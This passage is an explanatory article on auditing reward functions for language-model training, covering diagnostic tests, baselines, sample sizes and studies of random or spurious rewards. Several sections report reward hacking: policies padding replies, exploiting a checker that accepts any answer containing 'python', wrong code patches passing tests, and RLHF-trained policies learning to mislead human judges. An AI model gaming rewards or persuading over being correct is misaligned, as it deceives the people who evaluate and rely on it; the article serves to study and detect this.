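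**Swapping the prompt.** This test scores the same two replies under two prompts and compares the gap between their scores. Scoring only one reply can mislead, because a fitted model's scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which cancels when one reply's score is subtracted from the other's. Suppose a fitted model gives the replies "Canberra." and "Sydney." scores of 1.5 and −0.5 when the question is about Australia's capital, and 3.0 and 4.0 when it is about the largest city. "Canberra." scores higher under the wrong question, but its score minus that of "Sydney." falls from +2 to −1, as it should.

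A character count gives a gap of 2 under both questions, and one such result is enough to show that changing the prompt had no effect on the function's output. An untrained scorer's gap changes, but the direction depends on its random weights. A fitted model's gap should usually move towards the reply that fits the question, but not always, because people usually compare two on-topic replies and the model is trained on few irrelevant ones.

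One test is to change a sentence's meaning while keeping its length the same. For example, changing the year in "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969" to 1996 only reorders the characters, so a placeholder that counts characters or distinct characters gives both versions the same reward. A fitted model should score the true version higher in most pairs, provided that its network can detect the error. Reversing the roles of the people in a summary is a similar test, and Stiennon and colleagues' reward models scored the original higher more than 90% of the time.

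Another test shuffles the sentences of a reply that has three or more. A character count again gives both versions the same score. A learned reward model should favor the original by a smaller margin this time, since even Stiennon and colleagues' larger model preferred the original order only about three times in four. Replies whose sentences form a list don't suit this test because any order may be equally good.

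The untrained scorer can pass any of these tests by luck. Its pretrained network represents differences such as the one between coherent and jumbled text, and its random head may happen to score coherent text higher. It would then favor the original order in perhaps 70% of pairs. A modest majority on a single test is therefore weak evidence that the scorer was trained. Strong majorities on all the tests are much less likely to arise by chance. If the run's code is available, the reader can also reload the scorer with another random seed and see whether its preferences reverse.

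The opposite kind of edit, which changes the surface and keeps the meaning, shows how much a fitted model depends on a cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates such edits for text classifiers. A language model rewrites a text to remove one feature, a short program checks that the feature is gone, and a language model from another family checks that the meaning is unchanged. The researchers then measure how much the classifier's output changed. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. In the training data, the odds of one label were about ten times as high for texts with one feature as for texts without it, yet the feature had no reliable effect on either of the two classifiers tested. A correlation in the data is thus a reason to test for a shortcut, but doesn't prove that the model uses it.

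The same procedure can test a reward if an evaluator deletes the padding from a reply, checks that no information was lost, and compares the scores. If the reward is a character count, the score falls by exactly the number of characters removed. The score from a good learned reward model should stay level or rise, and a large fall means that the policy can earn reward by padding.

### Accuracy against the right baselines

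Measuring pairwise accuracy requires human comparisons not used in fitting. The character count has the same accuracy as the length-only baseline by definition, apart from ties. The untrained scorer does no better than guessing on average. A fitted model should beat the length-only baseline on the same pairs.

The baseline should be the higher of two scores, one from always choosing the longer answer and one from always choosing the shorter. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the discovery part of their procedure to RewardBench 2 and found that length and formatting were associated with the *rejected* answers in its Focus subset. On pairs like these, always choosing the longer answer would do worse than guessing, and always choosing the shorter would do better.

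Agreement between people gives a limit at the other end. If two people agree on a share $a$ of comparisons, no reward function can match more than

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

of individual people's choices, on average. This follows from the case in which people split in the same proportion on every pair, which is the case most favourable to a predictor. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a limit of about 84%. A reported accuracy of 92% on such labels would suggest that test pairs had leaked into the training data, or that something other than individual human choices had decided the labels.

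A fitted reward model can beat the baseline and still be unreliable. Huang and colleagues compared their reward models' choices with GPT-3.5's on the same pairs. The two larger models' choices matched GPT-3.5's 73% and 77% of the time. The smallest model's matched about 40% of the time, even though it was 62.8% accurate on human labels.

The last test repeats the measurement on pairs of equal length. A character count ties on every pair, and breaking the ties by guessing would give 50%. A fitted model that had learned only to prefer length would also fall to about 50%. Few pairs have exactly equal lengths, and allowing a small difference gives the character count a small advantage. Another way is to balance the test set by length, as Singhal and colleagues did with their training data, so that always choosing the longer reply scores 50%. This keeps more of the data.

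### How many pairs are enough

Accuracy measured on $n$ independent pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT figures, 61.5% for the learned reward model and 55.7% for length alone, make a good test case because the gap is small. With 500 pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.615 \times 0.385 / 500}$, or 2.2 points. The gap of 5.8 points is 2.7 standard errors, enough to separate the model from the baseline. With 100 pairs the standard error is 4.9 points and the gap is only 1.2 standard errors. The 95% interval then runs from about 52% to 71%, which includes the baseline and comes close to guessing.

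If the true accuracy is 61.5%, even a fresh sample of 500 pairs will show a significant gap (at the usual 5% level) only about three times in four.

These figures treat the baseline as exactly known, which is reasonable when it comes from all 19,600 comparisons in the dataset. If both accuracies come from the same 500 pairs, only the pairs on which the two methods disagree affect the comparison. A gap of 5.8 points means that the model is right on 29 more pairs than length is. If the methods disagree on 150 pairs, the standard error is about $\sqrt{150}$, or 12 pairs, and the gap is 2.4 standard errors. If they disagree on only 75, the gap is 3.3 standard errors. A reward that mostly follows length rarely disagrees with it, so a small advantage is easier to detect.

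The equal-length test needs 400 pairs, after discarding those of unequal length, to tell 55% from 50% at two standard errors. The test with edited pairs needs far fewer. If a fitted model prefers the true version 90% of the time, 30 pairs are enough, because the standard error under random guessing is 9 points and 90% is more than four standard errors above 50%.

| Test | Character count | Untrained scorer | Fitted reward model |
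|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset and fitting step | None | None, though a dataset may supply prompts | Both |
| Saved head | No weights at all | Missing, or saved without fitting | Present, with a held-out accuracy |
| Swap the prompt | Gap between replies unchanged | Gap changes in a direction set by luck | Gap moves towards the reply that fits |
| Change a fact at constant length | Tie | No dependable preference | Prefers the true version in most pairs |
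| Shuffle the sentences | Tie | Either order, depending on the head | Prefers the original, by a smaller margin |
| Pairwise accuracy | Equal to the length-only baseline | About 50% on average over heads | Above the baseline, below the limit from human agreement |
| Pairs of equal length | Tie, or 50% by guessing | About 50% on average over heads | Above 50% |

### Why the two curves don't settle it

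All three candidates can produce a rising reward, since the algorithm is designed to raise the score. It also matters which quantity is plotted, because Hugging Face's trainer logs the raw score and the reward after subtracting the KL penalty separately. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and the divergence falls from 40 to 10, the penalized reward rises by 1.5 even if the raw score hasn't changed.

A higher reward can also accompany a worse policy when the reward model is properly fitted. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, two runs with the smallest model reached a higher reward than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policy in those runs had started to run words together without spaces. Comparing policies at each summary length is a stricter test than looking at the reward curve. In the better runs, the trained policies beat the supervised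 models at every length, so longer summaries don't explain the whole gain.

A meaningless reward can sometimes raise a benchmark score. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, but replaced the answer check with a coin toss, so that each reply had an even chance of a reward of 1 or 0. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 points with a real answer check, and by 13.8 points with a reward for any reply that put something in the box meant for the final answer.

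With the coin toss, the average reward stays near 0.5 whatever the policy writes, so the reward curve was flat while the benchmark score improved. Kim and Seo's length-trained policies had a rising reward curve but lost quality. Reward curves and benchmark scores therefore can't be inferred from each other, and neither identifies the reward used in training.

Shao and colleagues looked for the cause of the gain in the model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without being able to run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in about 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. This shift alone can't account for the gain, because the trained model reached 70.8% accuracy. It would have reached only 60.9% if every answer had contained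 code and the accuracy of such answers had stayed the same.

Researchers disagree about how random rewards can strengthen a model's habits. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which GRPO uses to limit its updates, as PPO does. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain up to 0.1 in one round, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002, so habits that are already common gain the most. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in the same model. Their runs often improved with clipping turned off, and some got worse with it on. They propose that strong models benefit more because a random reward is less likely to go to a wrong answer when most answers are right.

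Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 questions word for word when given the first 60% of each. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced the gains to particular layers that retrieve memorised answers. On LiveMathBench, their leak-free control, accuracy improved only marginally. But the same questions improved there whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which they think may reflect better formatting of answers the model could already work out.

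Chen and colleagues object that a distilled Llama model also improved with random rewards, but they also state that its base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, which weakens the objection. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) have better evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies* because they generated their arithmetic problems synthetically. They compared two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more specialised data had begun. They trained both on the same replies with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the replies, its accuracy rose by 13.7 points on average and the earlier one's by 2.9.

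Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs improved from 20.5% to 68.5%, but without it no run got above 23%. The model must therefore already have had much of the ability that improved, but needed a suitable prompt to show it. The best runs overstate the effect, though, because picking them requires an answer key, which puts back some of the information that the random reward left out.

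Memorisation probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, but it can't explain gains on newly generated problems. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, consider the mechanism still open. The effect depends on the starting model, which is useful to know when auditing a run. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo2 models. In Chang and colleagues' control, random rewards raised a Qwen model's average on chat benchmarks by only one point.

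A second run with random rewards and the same starting model, prompts and number of steps shows how much of a benchmark gain comes from the reward. Giving the untrained model a better prompt is another control, and it requires no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least outperform the untrained model when the latter is given worked examples or told to reason step by step.

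### A fitted reward model without the story

A reward model can pass inspection and still lack the information it needs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) reported that standard training on human preferences made policies better at convincing people but not better at the task. In one experiment, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Researchers who had planned to extend the work reran this experiment and found two faults in the code.

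The code cut each story to 482 tokens before the policy received it, which in the great majority of cases removed the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument. It had learned from real human preferences, so a reader would have found a dataset, a fitting step and a saved head. But without the story it could not check the argument, and could only reward arguments that sounded right. In the rerun with the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the policies chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

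The researchers then gave both networks the full story, which required a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also had the policy reason in writing before it answered. The reward rose again, and this time accuracy rose substantially too.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers cut the stories again but kept the new model and the written reasoning. Accuracy was much lower than with the full stories, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline must therefore have also depended on the older model or the absence of written reasoning, and the researchers didn't test those two separately. They also reran only one of the experiments and didn't repeat the study with human judges.

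The original authors defended the design by arguing that human judges often have no time to read a long source, and that withholding it from the reward model imitates this. Such a setup is legitimate to study, but the paper hadn't mentioned that the source was withheld, and others had cited the paper as evidence about ordinary training.

The prompt swap would have exposed the problem if the reader had swapped each part of the prompt separately. The score would have changed with the question, but it would have stayed the same to the last decimal if only the story had changed, as a character count would.

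### What to report about a reward

A description of a reward should let a reader predict the results of these tests. For a fitted model, this means the source and number of the comparisons, the exact text that the network received, and its accuracy with the number of pairs behind it and the baselines beside it. It fits in a few lines (the figures are invented):

> The reward is a network with 7 billion parameters and a scalar head, fitted to 60,000 choices by paid labellers. Its input is the full question and the full reply. Its accuracy on 500 held-out pairs was 66% (standard error 2.1 points), compared with 57% for choosing the longer reply. On 400 further pairs with replies of equal length, its accuracy was 61% (standard error 2.4 points). Two labellers agreed on 73% of pairs.

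A placeholder needs less: "Reward: the number of different characters in the reply. No human data. Purpose: to check that the trainer runs."

Gupta and Joshi propose a longer list for rewards from automatic checkers. They ask researchers to name the checker and its version, since four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewordings. They also want error rates measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, because checkers can get worse as the policy changes. One checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when a stronger model had written them. The list also includes a trusted score plotted beside the training reward, more than one model family, baselines with random and format-only rewards, and a benchmark published after the models' training data ends.

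### Where a written rule is the better choice

Some goals are easier to state exactly than to learn from people's choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says a reward needn't be perfect but must be reliable enough that optimising it improves the real task, which is a sensible standard.

Code is the clearest case. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, and a learned reward model would have to guess the result from the text. For a check of this kind, Gupta and Joshi use

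$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers that the check accepts and $\rho^{-}$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A perfect check has $J = 1$ and a coin toss has $J = 0$. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language model judging the same answers accepted 33.6% of wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives 0.50.

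If the errors are random, a lower $J$ mostly slows learning down. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are far worse. In one controlled experiment with arithmetic tasks, researchers made a checker accept any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Tests for code can also accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from a standard software benchmark, an automated search found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. The tests need to be numerous and varied, and the policy should have no way to edit them.

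Rules also work well for format limits, because a program can check with certainty whether a reply parses as valid data or ends properly. But a rule is hard to combine with a learned score, whose zero point is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues give a summary a fixed score of −1 if it doesn't end within the token limit. Their largest reward model gave −3.4 to one of their supervised model's finished summaries, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher. Hugging Face's trainer instead subtracts a constant from the learned score, but that score has no clear meaning for unfinished text. A fixed score well below the range of scores for finished replies avoids both problems.

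In other tasks, the target really is a length. For example, a policy that writes appointment reminders has to keep each one within the 160 characters of a standard text message. One line of code can check this limit exactly, while a reward model would have to learn it from people's choices and would probably get it only roughly right. The check can ignore the prompt because the limit is the same for every message. It doesn't measure whether the reminder gives the correct time, so the content needs a second reward.
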